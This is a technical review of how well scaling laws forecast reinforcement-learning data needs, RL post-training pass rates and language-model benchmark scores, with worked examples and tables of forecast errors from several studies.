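Learning curves in reinforcement learning are noisy, and an agent can pass a target and then drop below it again. Before step 5, the team therefore uses isotonic regression to replace each curve with the closest one that never falls, and reads off when that curve first reaches the target.

### How the held-out tests went

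Rybkin and colleagues tested extrapolation in three ways. On all three suites, they fitted the budget law without the two largest budgets and compared its predictions with the best UTDs at those budgets. On Gym, they fitted the data formula twice, once without the two UTDs that needed the most data and once without the two that needed the most compute. Also on Gym, they fitted batch size and learning rate at UTDs of 1 to 8 and used the fits at 0.5 and 16.

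The predicted values are close to the measured ones in all the paper's charts, but neither the main text nor the appendices give a figure for the error. The third test is the most informative because it has a baseline. Agents with extrapolated settings needed less data than agents with settings tuned at a single UTD, and the advantage grew as UTD rose.

These extrapolations go only a factor of two beyond the fitted range of UTDs, whereas the best loss forecasts for language models extrapolate by a factor of a hundred or more. Holding out two UTDs on Gym leaves three or four to fit a formula with three constants, so a close fit to those points is almost no evidence for the formula.

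### Adding model size

Fu and colleagues, an overlapping team, gave the planner a second way to spend compute, a larger network. They added a term for model size to the data formula:

$$D_J(\sigma, N) = D_J^{\min} + \left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The combination of UTD $\sigma$ and model size $N$ that uses the least compute for a given amount of data satisfies $\alpha\,(a/\sigma)^{\alpha} = \beta\,(b/N)^{\beta}$. The best UTD and model size therefore grow together, along a straight line on logarithmic axes. Hoffmann and colleagues' loss surface has the same balance between model size and tokens.

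They fitted the formula on four simulated humanoid tasks, with UTDs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and network widths of up to 2,048, and this time reported the errors. The predicted amount of data was off by an average of 10.0% for the settings in the fit, 14.9% for the interpolation set and 18.0% for the extrapolation set. The extrapolation set went up to a UTD of 16 or a width of 4,096, twice the largest fitted values. The interpolation set also included some settings outside the fitted range, with a UTD of 12.

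The error was already 10.0% on the fitted settings, so noise and the formula's poor fit account for much of the total, and doubling the extrapolation distance added only a few points. But 18% is a large error when deciding whether to double the UTD again. On DeepMind Control, the earlier fit implies that going from a UTD of 4 to 8 saves about 7% of the data, less than half the typical error. Such forecasts are therefore more reliable for estimating roughly how long an agent must train than for judging whether one more doubling is worth the compute. Some errors will cancel between neighbouring settings, so the comparison may be a little more accurate than this suggests.

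At equal compute, agents that followed the fitted plan for growing both the model and the update-to-data (UTD) ratio needed less data than agents that grew only one of them. On average, agents that grew only the UTD ratio needed 1.26 times as much data, and agents that grew only the model needed 1.11 times as much. Fu and colleagues suggest growing the model with a mild increase in the UTD ratio as a starting point.

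### Why a 49% error in batch size did little harm

The same study fitted the best batch size as a function of UTD and model size, and the fit was off by 48.9% on average. A plain power law in both was off by 55.1%. These errors had little effect on the agents, though they were much larger than the errors for data.

One reason is that the measured best batch size is itself uncertain by about 50%. Batch sizes over a wide range work about equally well, so the measured value depends on which random seeds the team ran. The best batch size also varied by a factor of about 40 between small and large models at a UTD of 8, so a rule that is off by half still puts each model in the right range.

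Fu and colleagues also measured the penalty for moving away from the predicted batch size:

| Batch size, relative to the prediction | Data needed, relative to the prediction |
|---|---|
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 1.52 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 1.26 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 1.22 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.16 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.19 |
| 8 to 16 | 1.30 |

A moderate change carries a penalty of 16% to 22%, about as large as the penalty for growing only the UTD. In a direct test, though, the team kept its recommended UTDs and model sizes but used one batch size for every budget, and the agents needed only 3% more data on average.

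The explanation for the 40-fold range matters to anyone who tunes on small models. The Q-network learns from targets it produces itself, and a small network's targets generalise badly. A large batch moves the network more precisely towards those bad targets, so its error on new experience rises. The team calls this TD-overfitting, after the temporal-difference error that value-based training minimises.

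To check the cause, the researchers trained a second network alongside the first, solely to imitate the first network's targets. When the first network was small, the second had a high error on new experience, regardless of its own size. A batch size tuned on a small agent will therefore usually be too small for a large one.

### Constants that belong to one task

A fit for one task is of little use for predicting another. When Fu and colleagues fitted tasks separately, the UTD exponent was 0.15 for a crawling humanoid and 2.53 for the same humanoid standing. Doubling the UTD therefore removes 10% of the UTD term for crawling and 83% for standing. The crawling fit also has a constant $a$ of about 260,000, though no UTD in the study was above 16. The runs probably cannot separate the UTD term from the minimum amount of data, so a fit like this should not be extrapolated far beyond them.

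For 13 other tasks, the team reused runs from earlier work with a constant batch size. Larger models or higher UTDs sometimes made those agents worse, and separate fits became unstable, so the team fitted shared exponents for the tasks in each group. The formula cannot represent such reversals, because in it a larger model always reduces the data needed. A reversal also occurred on one of the four main tasks, where a network of width 2,048 did worse than one of width 1,024 at low UTDs.

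The best way to split a budget between UTD and model size is harder to predict than the total data and compute used. Fu and colleagues fit the best UTD and model size as power laws in the budget in their main text, but describe these values as unpredictable in an appendix. To test whether noise was the cause, they ran at least 50 seeds for each setting of the crawling task. The total data and compute at each budget followed a clear trend, but the best UTD and model size still did not. Many combinations perform almost as well as the best one, so which one scores highest is partly chance. Similarly, many splits between parameters and tokens give a language model nearly the same loss.

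The recommended plan also depends on how the planner counts compute and prices data. Rybkin and colleagues include batch size in their count, while Fu and colleagues leave it out because larger batches run in parallel and add little time. Large models work best with large batches, so a team that pays per operation would find them more expensive than Fu and colleagues' formula implies.

Both studies convert data into an equivalent amount of compute based on how long the simulator takes to generate it. Rybkin and colleagues count each step of experience as $10^{10}$ FLOP on DeepMind Control and only $10^{4}$ on IsaacGym. A physical robot gathers experience far more slowly, which would raise the best updates-to-data (UTD) ratio, possibly beyond the range either team tested. All the evidence comes from simulated control, and the networks in the first study had only 150,000 to 5 million parameters.

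### Forecasting the score itself

The value-based studies fix a return and predict the resources needed to reach it. A planner may instead want to predict performance from compute, but then has to deal with returns that rise unevenly. Two earlier lines of work found ways around this problem.

*Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) replaces an agent's return with its intrinsic performance, the least training compute that any agent in the study needed to reach the same return. If the most efficient agent to reach a return of 12 used $10^{15}$ FLOP, every agent with that return has an intrinsic performance of $10^{15}$. The measure rises smoothly and lets a planner find the best model size for each compute budget. It cannot forecast the return from a larger compute budget, because it already expresses performance in units of compute.

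Performance was easier to measure in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) because two players can play each other. Jones trained agents with AlphaZero, which learns through self-play and search, and rated them with Elo, the chess rating system. Elo rose predictably with compute, and this relationship changed predictably with board size, so a forecaster could study small boards to learn about larger ones.

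Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, extend Elo ratings to single-player games. They run every pair of agents on the same 1,024 reserved game levels, count the agent with the higher return on each level as the winner, and compute ratings from the win rates. A random player has a rating of zero. Their agents use an actor-critic method, which trains a network to choose actions directly, with a second output that estimates their value. The agents learn from each batch as it arrives, without a replay buffer, so the main trade is between model size and the number of game frames.

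The team worked on two games with randomly generated levels, the shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. It fitted power laws for batch size and learning rate on budgets of up to $10^{16}$ FLOP and tested them at $10^{17}$. The predicted settings gave returns 0.9% below the best found in Starpilot and 2.0% below in Craftax. The team then ran isoFLOP slices from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP and fitted the best model size and Elo at each budget.

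At $10^{18}$ FLOP, the predicted model size was 31% too large in Starpilot and 3% too large in Craftax. Agents of the predicted size were only slightly weaker than the best agents, with expected win rates against them of about 49% in Starpilot and 46% in Craftax. The table gives the Elo forecasts, and its last column converts each error into compute, using the fitted gain of 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax.

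| Game | Compute (FLOP) | Extrapolation factor | Forecast Elo | Measured Elo | Compute-equivalent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | $10^{18}$ | 10 | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | 1.5 times |
| Craftax | $10^{18}$ | 10 | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | 1.6 times |
| Starpilot | $10^{19}$ | 100 | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | 2.2 times |
| Craftax | $10^{19}$ | 100 | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | 2.3 times |

At 100 times the compute, both agents were about 80 points weaker than forecast. An agent as strong as the forecast would beat them about 61% of the time. The law would predict their actual strength at less than half the compute they used. The team ran only one model size at that budget, so the shortfall could come from errors in the curve, the recommended settings, or both. Still, a similar law fitted to average return was much less accurate at $10^{18}$ FLOP, and in Craftax it did not fit the smaller runs either.

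Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Elo ratings only compare agents within the study and don't measure whether an agent completes the task. The largest Craftax run did, however, set a record on the game's usual score, reaching 54.0% against a previous best of 20.6%. It used 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent, because the plan minimised compute without trying to limit simulated data.

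The frontier in Craftax also didn't follow a power law. A larger model did better than a smaller one at $10^{14}$ FLOP, worse at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and better again at $10^{15}$. The team thinks that agents first learn to fight enemies, then forget how to fight as they learn to enter a dungeon, which gives more reward. An agent that replaces one skill with another doesn't need extra capacity, so the smaller model benefits from seeing more frames. The team therefore left the $10^{14}$ budget out of its Craftax fit. A forecaster whose largest runs used about $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP would have concluded that the best model size shrinks as compute grows.

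### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Because the model generates its own training data, producing data uses compute, and the two can't be budgeted separately. A planner wants to know what pass rate more compute will produce and how best to use that compute.

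The largest test of such forecasts comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the pass rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve,

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}},$$

where $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute that achieves half the possible gain and $B$ the steepness. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and continued the run to 100,000. A larger mixture-of-experts model went from 16,000 fitted hours to 45,000. In both cases the later points follow the curve closely on the chart.

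That is a weaker test than it looks, because most of the improvement came in the first half of the run. Under its fitted constants ($A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$, $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$ GPU-hours), the 8-billion-parameter model reached 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000, so the second half could raise the pass rate by at most 0.03. Three repeated runs of a smaller version gave ceilings that differed by up to 0.015 in either direction, and the team adopted 0.02 as its margin of error. A forecast of no further improvement would have missed by little more than that margin.

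The choice of formula mattered much more. The table gives the ceiling each formula predicts for this model, whose pass rate levels off near 0.65.

| Formula | Fitted to 1,500–50,000 GPU-hours | Fitted to 5,000–50,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| Power law with a ceiling | 1.0 | 0.74 |

At high compute the S-shaped curve turns into the power law, $A - D/C^{B}$, with $D$ a constant. The two differ early in the run, where the power law bends the wrong way, so including that data in the fit gives a ceiling that is far too high. The power law recovered the right ceiling only when fitted to high-compute data alone, such as the stretch from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, which a forecaster working from short runs does not have. The search for the S-shaped curve's ceiling covered only values from 0.45 to 0.80, which ruled out 1.0, but the estimate was well inside that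 range.

A fitted curve would not have predicted the failures in this study. The team's baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and its version of DeepSeek's published recipe broke down after about 6,000. In both, a growing share of the model's answers ran past the length limit, and training usually went wrong once that share reached 10% to 15%. The final recipe, ScaleRL, kept the share below 5% for most of the run. Khatri and colleagues advise developers to monitor this share because it gives an earlier warning than the pass rate.

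Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tried to forecast across model sizes. They define loss as one minus the pass rate and fit it as a power law in compute, with an exponent that rises with model size $N$ and levels off:

$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}.$$

The formula for $k$ was fitted to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from one family, then used to predict how fast a 72-billion-parameter model would improve. The prediction lies close to the measured line, and the fits explain more than 99% of the variation. However, the formula gives only the slope, so forecasting the loss also requires the new model's starting level.

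The law from Tan and colleagues has no floor on the failure rate, so it implies that the pass rate approaches 100% with enough compute. The run by Khatri and colleagues levelled off near 65%. The two results are compatible if the law describes only the steep part of training, and Tan and colleagues say their runs were in a phase of rapid improvement. Extending the law much further would produce the same error as the power law in the table.

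Repeating problems did less harm here than repeating text does in ordinary training, probably because the model writes new attempts each time it is given a problem. Tan and colleagues held the total number of training examples fixed and found no significant loss from using each problem up to 25 times, but at 100 times the models overfitted.

The closest counterpart to the UTD is the number of attempts per problem. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines the sampling compute budget as the product of problems per batch, attempts per problem and update steps. With few attempts per problem, a model improves quickly and then stalls, while with more attempts it improves more slowly at first but ends up performing better. The best number of attempts rose with the budget along an S-shaped curve and leveled off at about 512, in tests of up to 2,048.

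Khatri and colleagues found that the number of attempts hardly mattered, but they varied it only from 8 to 32 with the total batch held fixed. More attempts make the model more reliable on easy problems it can already solve, and give it a chance of finding a rare correct solution on hard ones. The level at which extra attempts stop helping depends on the model, the number of problems and their difficulty, so a developer has to measure it again for each new combination.

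## Can a compute budget predict benchmark scores?

A compute budget predicts some benchmark scores well and others badly. When the training recipe is fixed and the extrapolation is short, forecasts for common benchmarks are typically off by about two points out of 100. For longer extrapolations, the error ranges from under one point to more than ten, depending on the benchmark. Across models from many developers, compute sets only a rough upper limit on the score, and for mathematics that limit has kept rising.

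### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

A benchmark marks each answer right or wrong, which discards most of what loss measures. Suppose more training raises the probability a model gives the right answer to a four-option question from 10% to 30%. Its loss on that question falls a lot, but its score doesn't change if a wrong option still has 40%. Small models therefore score near chance (25% on four-option questions, about zero when the model has to write the answer) while their loss improves steadily. Marin reports that the Delphi models' accuracy stays near chance below about $10^{21}$ FLOP, even when the underlying probabilities are improving smoothly.

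Benchmark scores level off at 100%, or lower if the answer key contains mistakes. They are also noisy. The science benchmark OpenBookQA has 500 test questions, so a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 2.2 points. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 exam questions, the standard error for a model that also gets half right is about 0.4 points.

Scores also depend on the training data. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics with models trained on web text alone. Scores on code and mathematics rose with compute for the models trained on the mixture, but the web-only models stayed at chance on both at budgets of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a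 usable assistant, also makes scores vary, and pre-training compute doesn't include it.

### Forecasting in two steps

One way around the floor is to predict a quantity that changes smoothly, either loss or the probability of the right answer, at the larger scale and then convert it to accuracy with a second curve. Gadre and colleagues forecast the loss of an overtrained model and used this approach to predict the average error over a suite of tasks, but they found single tasks harder to predict.

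In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted scores on individual tasks for two models from the Allen Institute for AI. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion and was trained on 5 trillion. The predictions came from a "ladder" of 16 small runs, which combined four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of data, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The whole ladder used about 1% of the targets' compute. Its largest run used about 80 times less compute than the first target and 200 times less than the second.

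The forecast for each benchmark took two fits:

1. Bhagia and colleagues measured each small model's task loss, which is its loss on the text of the correct answer, and fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' additive surface to the 16 values.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 copies saved during the same runs. They added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, because the small models were too weak to show the top of the curve.

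They measured the loss on each option's text and took the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. In the more familiar format, the model sees all the options and names a letter. Models can't do that reliably until they have several billion parameters, so nearly all the scores in the ladder would have been at chance. The table gives the forecast and actual accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
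|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The first four forecasts are within about two points of the result, and the last four are off by 6.9 points on average. Accuracy on the two ARC benchmarks, which consist of school science questions, was much higher than forecast because both steps erred in the same direction. The surface overestimated the task loss, and the second curve underestimated accuracy even when given the true loss. On Social IQa, the two steps erred in opposite directions, so their errors partly cancelled.

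These eight benchmarks were also easier to forecast than eight chosen at random would have been, because Bhagia and colleagues left out two others, BoolQ and Winogrande, whose scores did not rise steadily along the ladder.

The forecasts were more accurate for the difference between the two large models than for the score of either. The average error was about 4 points for a score but only 0.8 points for the gain from 7 to 13 billion parameters, because most of the error was common to both models. A planner who only wants to know how much the larger model would improve scores could still use such a forecast, although the OpenBookQA score fell by 0.8 points when it was forecast to rise by 0.7.

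### Forecasting in one step

Krajewski and colleagues skip the intermediate quantity and fit accuracy directly to compute. If $Q$ is the accuracy, rescaled so that chance counts as zero, their law is

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

Like an excess loss, the left side falls as a power law towards zero, where accuracy is perfect. Accuracy itself follows an S-shaped curve. With $\alpha = 0.25$, as in the toy law, each sixteenfold increase in compute halves $-\log Q$, which is the same as taking the square root of the accuracy. A model that scores 4% at 1 unit of compute would therefore score 20% at 16 units, 45% at 256, 67% at 4,096 and 82% at 65,536.

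Scores near the floor also make poor data for fitting. If the smallest model in the example had scored 2% instead of 4%, a curve through the first two points would forecast 52% at 256 units instead of 45%. Krajewski and colleagues therefore fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance.

They used models with 20 training tokens per parameter and budgets from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, then predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The mean error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 for a broken power law with one bend. Errors ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. On the toy curve, a two-point error is equivalent to about 25% of the compute at a score of 45% and about 67% at a score of 82%.

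The team then compared the direct fits with two versions of the two-step route on the same runs. The last column shows the share of variation in the fitted runs that each method explained.

| Method | Mean error on larger runs (points) | Variation explained in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.5 | 98.6% |
| Direct broken power law | 2.0 | 99.3% |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 94.3% |
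| Two steps, S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 97.4% |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the gap to compounding, in which an error in the predicted loss passes into the second curve and is amplified. On ARC-Challenge, they show that the S-shaped two-step fit matched the small runs better than the broken power law did but extrapolated worse. Compounding clearly happens, as in Bhagia and colleagues' ARC forecasts. But on average the two-step fits also matched the data less closely within the fitted range, so part of the gap probably comes from a poor fit rather than from having two stages.

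Bhagia and colleagues also tried a one-step version. The two-step route was better on MMLU and HellaSwag, but an alternative did better on some other benchmarks. Their setting was harder because they extrapolated much further and their models were trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Both studies include HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short description. On that benchmark, the two-step forecasts were off by 1.2 and 2.1 points at 80 and 200 times the compute, while the direct power law was off by 3.0 points at no more than 6.7 times. On ARC-Challenge, the direct law was off by 0.7 points and the two-step forecasts by more than 10. Neither route is better on every benchmark, and nobody has compared them on the same models at a hundred times the compute.

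The direct law also extends to other ratios of tokens to parameters if its right side is changed to $A/N^{a} + B/D^{b}$. This version had a mean error of 1.8 points, or 6.4% of the score, when tested on the largest runs and on a ratio of 160 that the fit had not included. All the models used the same recipe, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that the law is reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by benchmark.

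### When every small model is at chance

The Delphi suite is harder to forecast because almost all of its small models are below that threshold. Marin forecast the largest model's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval (short programming problems) in two steps. The team first used its scaling law to extrapolate the smooth measures, which are the log-probability of each option for MMLU's multiple-choice questions and the loss on the correct text for GSM8K and HumanEval. It then converted these measures to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The Delphi models could not be used to fit this curve, so the team fitted it to outside models, including the Qwen 3, Llama and OLMo 2 families.

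This assumes that a Delphi model scores as well as an outside model that assigns the same probability to the right answer, even though the two trained on different text. The release page reports an error of 0.2% for the loss forecast but none for the three benchmarks.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* tested other ways of forecasting the GSM8K score of the largest Delphi model, which was actually 25.9%. An S-shaped curve fitted to the accuracy of models trained with up to $10^{20}$ FLOP gave a forecast 13 points too low. Including models up to $10^{22}$ FLOP, a tenth of the largest model's compute, only reduced the error to 12 points.

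The paper's alternative is to make the benchmark easier by adjustable amounts, so that even small models score above zero. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution. Another shows the whole solution with some of the words masked. A third mixes the model's predictions for each next word with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. With a hint level $H$, where zero is the original benchmark, the researchers fitted one formula to all models and all hint levels:

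$$S(C, H) = \max\left(F,\; S_0 + \frac{S_1 - S_0}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}\right).$$

$S$ is the score, $F$ its floor, and $S_0$ and $S_1$ the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve. The formula adds the hint and compute terms, so one more unit of hint has the same effect as multiplying compute by $10^{\beta_2/\beta_1}$. The forecast for a large model is the formula's value at that model's compute with no hints ($H = 0$).

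Using the mixing method and models of at most $10^{20}$ FLOP, the team forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times the compute to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. When they repeated the test with nine sets of small models, the mean error was 3.3 points. That accuracy depended on training several copies of each small model with different random seeds; with a single seed per budget, the mean error was 10.2 points.

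Hinted forecasts also worked on four families of post-trained models, with parameter count in place of compute. Over these families and Delphi, their median error on three mathematics and reasoning benchmarks was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary fit. The ordinary fit did worst when it used two small Qwen2.5 models to forecast a score near 100% for a larger one that scored 12%. The hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points.

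Developers may change the recipe from one model size to the next, so these families aren't controlled experiments. The researchers also already had the large models' scores when they chose the formula. The method needs a correct worked solution to every problem.

### Letting a network learn the curve

Some benchmark scores level off for a while and others get worse with scale, and a fixed formula can't fit all of these patterns. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small neural network to continue the curves. They trained it on 144 public training runs, each scored on 66 benchmarks at many points. Given a new run's scores from the first 20% of training and the model's current loss on each of 256,000 tokens, the network predicts the remaining scores.

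The network's mean error was 1.99 points over the 66 benchmarks, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve that maps average loss to accuracy. The curve had the advantage of using the true later loss, which a forecaster would have to predict. The network also held up better on model families it had not seen, where the errors of the S-shaped curves were about four times as large as on repeats of familiar runs.

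Most of the gain probably comes from the run's own early scores, which the S-shaped curves did not use. On the ten best-known benchmarks, the mean error was 3.6 points for the S-shaped curve, about 2.1 for a version of the network given early scores but no losses, and 1.8 for the full network.

The network needs the first fifth of a run, so it can help a developer decide whether to stop or continue, but not choose a budget before training starts. Its uncertainty ranges were nearly right, with 77.6% of scores falling inside ranges meant to contain 80%. The error on BoolQ, one of the benchmarks that Bhagia and colleagues had set aside, was still 5.3 points.

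### How many benchmarks scale reliably?

The studies so far mostly chose benchmarks whose scores follow a predictable trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data on loss and task scores to find out how common such benchmarks are. A simple law linking loss to task score fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

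The usual reply is that loss still ranks models correctly when they all trained on the same data, and Krajewski and colleagues' results support this. Their models shared one data mixture, and S-shaped curves relating loss or similar measures to accuracy explained more than 95% of the variation, so lower loss nearly always meant a higher score. A developer choosing between two models needs only their order, but a forecaster needs the whole curve, which is the stricter property that Lourie, Hu and Cho's 39% describes.

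Loss does not reliably rank models from different families. *Hinted Scaling Laws* took seven weak models with nearly equal scores on each of two hard benchmarks, established their true order with thousands of attempts per problem, and compared it with the order of their losses on correct solutions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the agreement was 0.33 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Models this similar are a severe test, but a developer who changes the training data between two runs still shouldn't rely on loss alone to choose between them.

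### Frontiers across many developers

A planner who hasn't trained a ladder of smaller models can look at what other developers achieved with a similar compute budget. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collects scores for about 7,000 post-trained models and estimates the compute used to pre-train each one's base model. For each benchmark, it draws a frontier at the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed. It uses this quantile instead of the best score because a few models have anomalous results.

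The frontier is an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute. To place it at the 98th percentile, the fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a frontier fitted to one period's models still lay above about 98% of the next period's models. They ran this test three times, using periods of roughly three months up to March 2025.

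| Benchmark | What it tests | Frontier score at $10^{24}$ FLOP | Did the frontier hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 56% | Yes, within 2 percentage points of the target share |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes, within 2 points |
| BBH | Assorted reasoning puzzles | 70% | Yes, within 2 points |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes, within 2 points |
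| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Less well, at first |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | No, too many later models exceeded it |

A tolerance of two percentage points is fairly loose when the target is for 2% of new models to lie above the curve, because a frontier could pass with 4% above it. Compute also helped less than one would expect from the smooth curves. The average calibration error on the next period was 2.2 points for the S-shaped frontier and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

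The tests also covered only compute levels that appeared in both periods, so they show that a frontier can remain valid for a few months, but not that it extends to larger budgets than any yet used. To test a longer period, the team scored about 2,400 more models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old frontiers still lay above the best of these models on most benchmarks, with mathematics again the main exception.

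Mathematics scores kept rising because post-training can add so much to them. On MMLU-Pro, raw pre-trained models already score close to the frontier, so post-training can add little. On mathematics and instruction-following, they score far below it. As developers improved their post-training methods, scores rose with no change in pre-training compute, the only compute shown on the horizontal axis. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is probably a large part of this, and it can use a great deal of compute that is not included there.

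In a second fit, which uses model size and release date instead of compute, the frontier score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of the data. Training such a model on 13 trillion tokens would take about $10^{24}$ FLOP, and at that budget the compute frontier gives 54% for mathematics. A planner who took 54% as a limit in 2026 would have been far too pessimistic.

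Leaked test questions could also raise scores. Zhang and colleagues checked whether newer models did better on the 2025 AIME competition than expected from their scores on an older mathematics test. The difference was positive but not statistically significant ($p = 0.15$), so modest leakage remains possible.

### Release date as a rival to compute

If better methods raise scores at a fixed budget, a model's release date may predict its score better than its compute does. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard. Two fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted the score directly from release date or compute. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, either an Elo rating from human votes or the main component of the models' scores across benchmarks, and then converted it to a score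 on the target benchmark. The most accurate method used release date to predict the main component, closely followed by the one that used release date to predict Elo.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) suggests that compute adds little once the release date is known because later models are also larger, so the two predictors contain much of the same information. In its statistical analysis of many benchmarks, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor behind models' scores. Among the 58 models with known compute, correcting the scores for date reduced that factor's share of the common variation by 16.5 percentage points, while correcting for both date and compute reduced it by only 9.3.

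*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an AI agent can fix real bugs in open-source software. It forecast a success rate by early 2026 of roughly 55% with a simple set-up, and roughly 85% if developers put a lot of effort into prompts and tools. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and with a minimal set-up the best models scored in the mid-70s by early 2026. The high forecast was a few points too high and the low one about 20 points too low, because the set-up mattered much less for newer models than for older ones.

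A date-based forecast predicts the scores of next year's leading models. Its trend combines the effects of larger budgets, better methods and more post-training, so a developer with a fixed budget can't use it to predict the score of a particular run with $10^{24}$ FLOP, or the gain from doubling that compute.

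## What happens when methods change along the way?

A frontier is fitted to one training recipe, so it no longer describes the large run if the developer first adopts a better architecture, optimiser or data mix. The size of the resulting error depends on whether the new method shifts the frontier by the same factor at every budget or changes its slope.

### A shifted frontier

Suppose a new method needs half the compute to reach any given loss. On logarithmic axes, the line of excess loss against compute shifts left without changing slope. Under the toy law, the old curve forecasts a loss of 1.925 at 4,096 units of compute (a unit is $10^{18}$ FLOP), but the new method reaches 1.905. The team can easily correct the forecast by comparing the two methods in small runs, measuring the factor of two, and reading the old curve at twice the compute. Small runs are enough because, as Forethought's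 *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out, a method whose advantage is the same at every scale needs testing at only one.

A change in method does more harm when it happens partway through a sweep. Suppose the team uses the old method at 1 and 16 units and the new one at 256, and the losses are 2.800, 2.300 and 2.010. A curve fitted to these points has an irreducible loss of 1.61 instead of the true 1.80, because the fit attributes the improvement in method to compute. Its forecast at 4,096 units is 1.842, which is 0.063 too low, and its forecast at 65,536 units is below 1.80, a loss no run could reach.

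### Two frontiers that cross

If the new method changes the slope, its advantage varies with compute, and the method that is better at small scale may be worse at large scale. Suppose method A follows the toy law, with an exponent of 0.25. Method B has the same irreducible loss and a steeper exponent of 0.30, but its excess loss at 1 unit of compute is 32% higher. The last column shows how much compute A needs to match B, as a multiple of B's compute.

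| Compute (units) | Loss of A | Loss of B | Compute A needs to match B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.800 | 3.120 | 0.33 times |
| 16 | 2.300 | 2.374 | 0.57 times |
| 256 | 2.050 | 2.050 | 1.00 times |
| 4,096 | 1.925 | 1.909 | 1.74 times |
| 65,536 | 1.863 | 1.847 | 3.03 times |

In a sweep that stops at 16 units of compute, method A does better at every size. If a team then trains A with 4,096 units, method B could have matched the resulting model with 63% of the compute.

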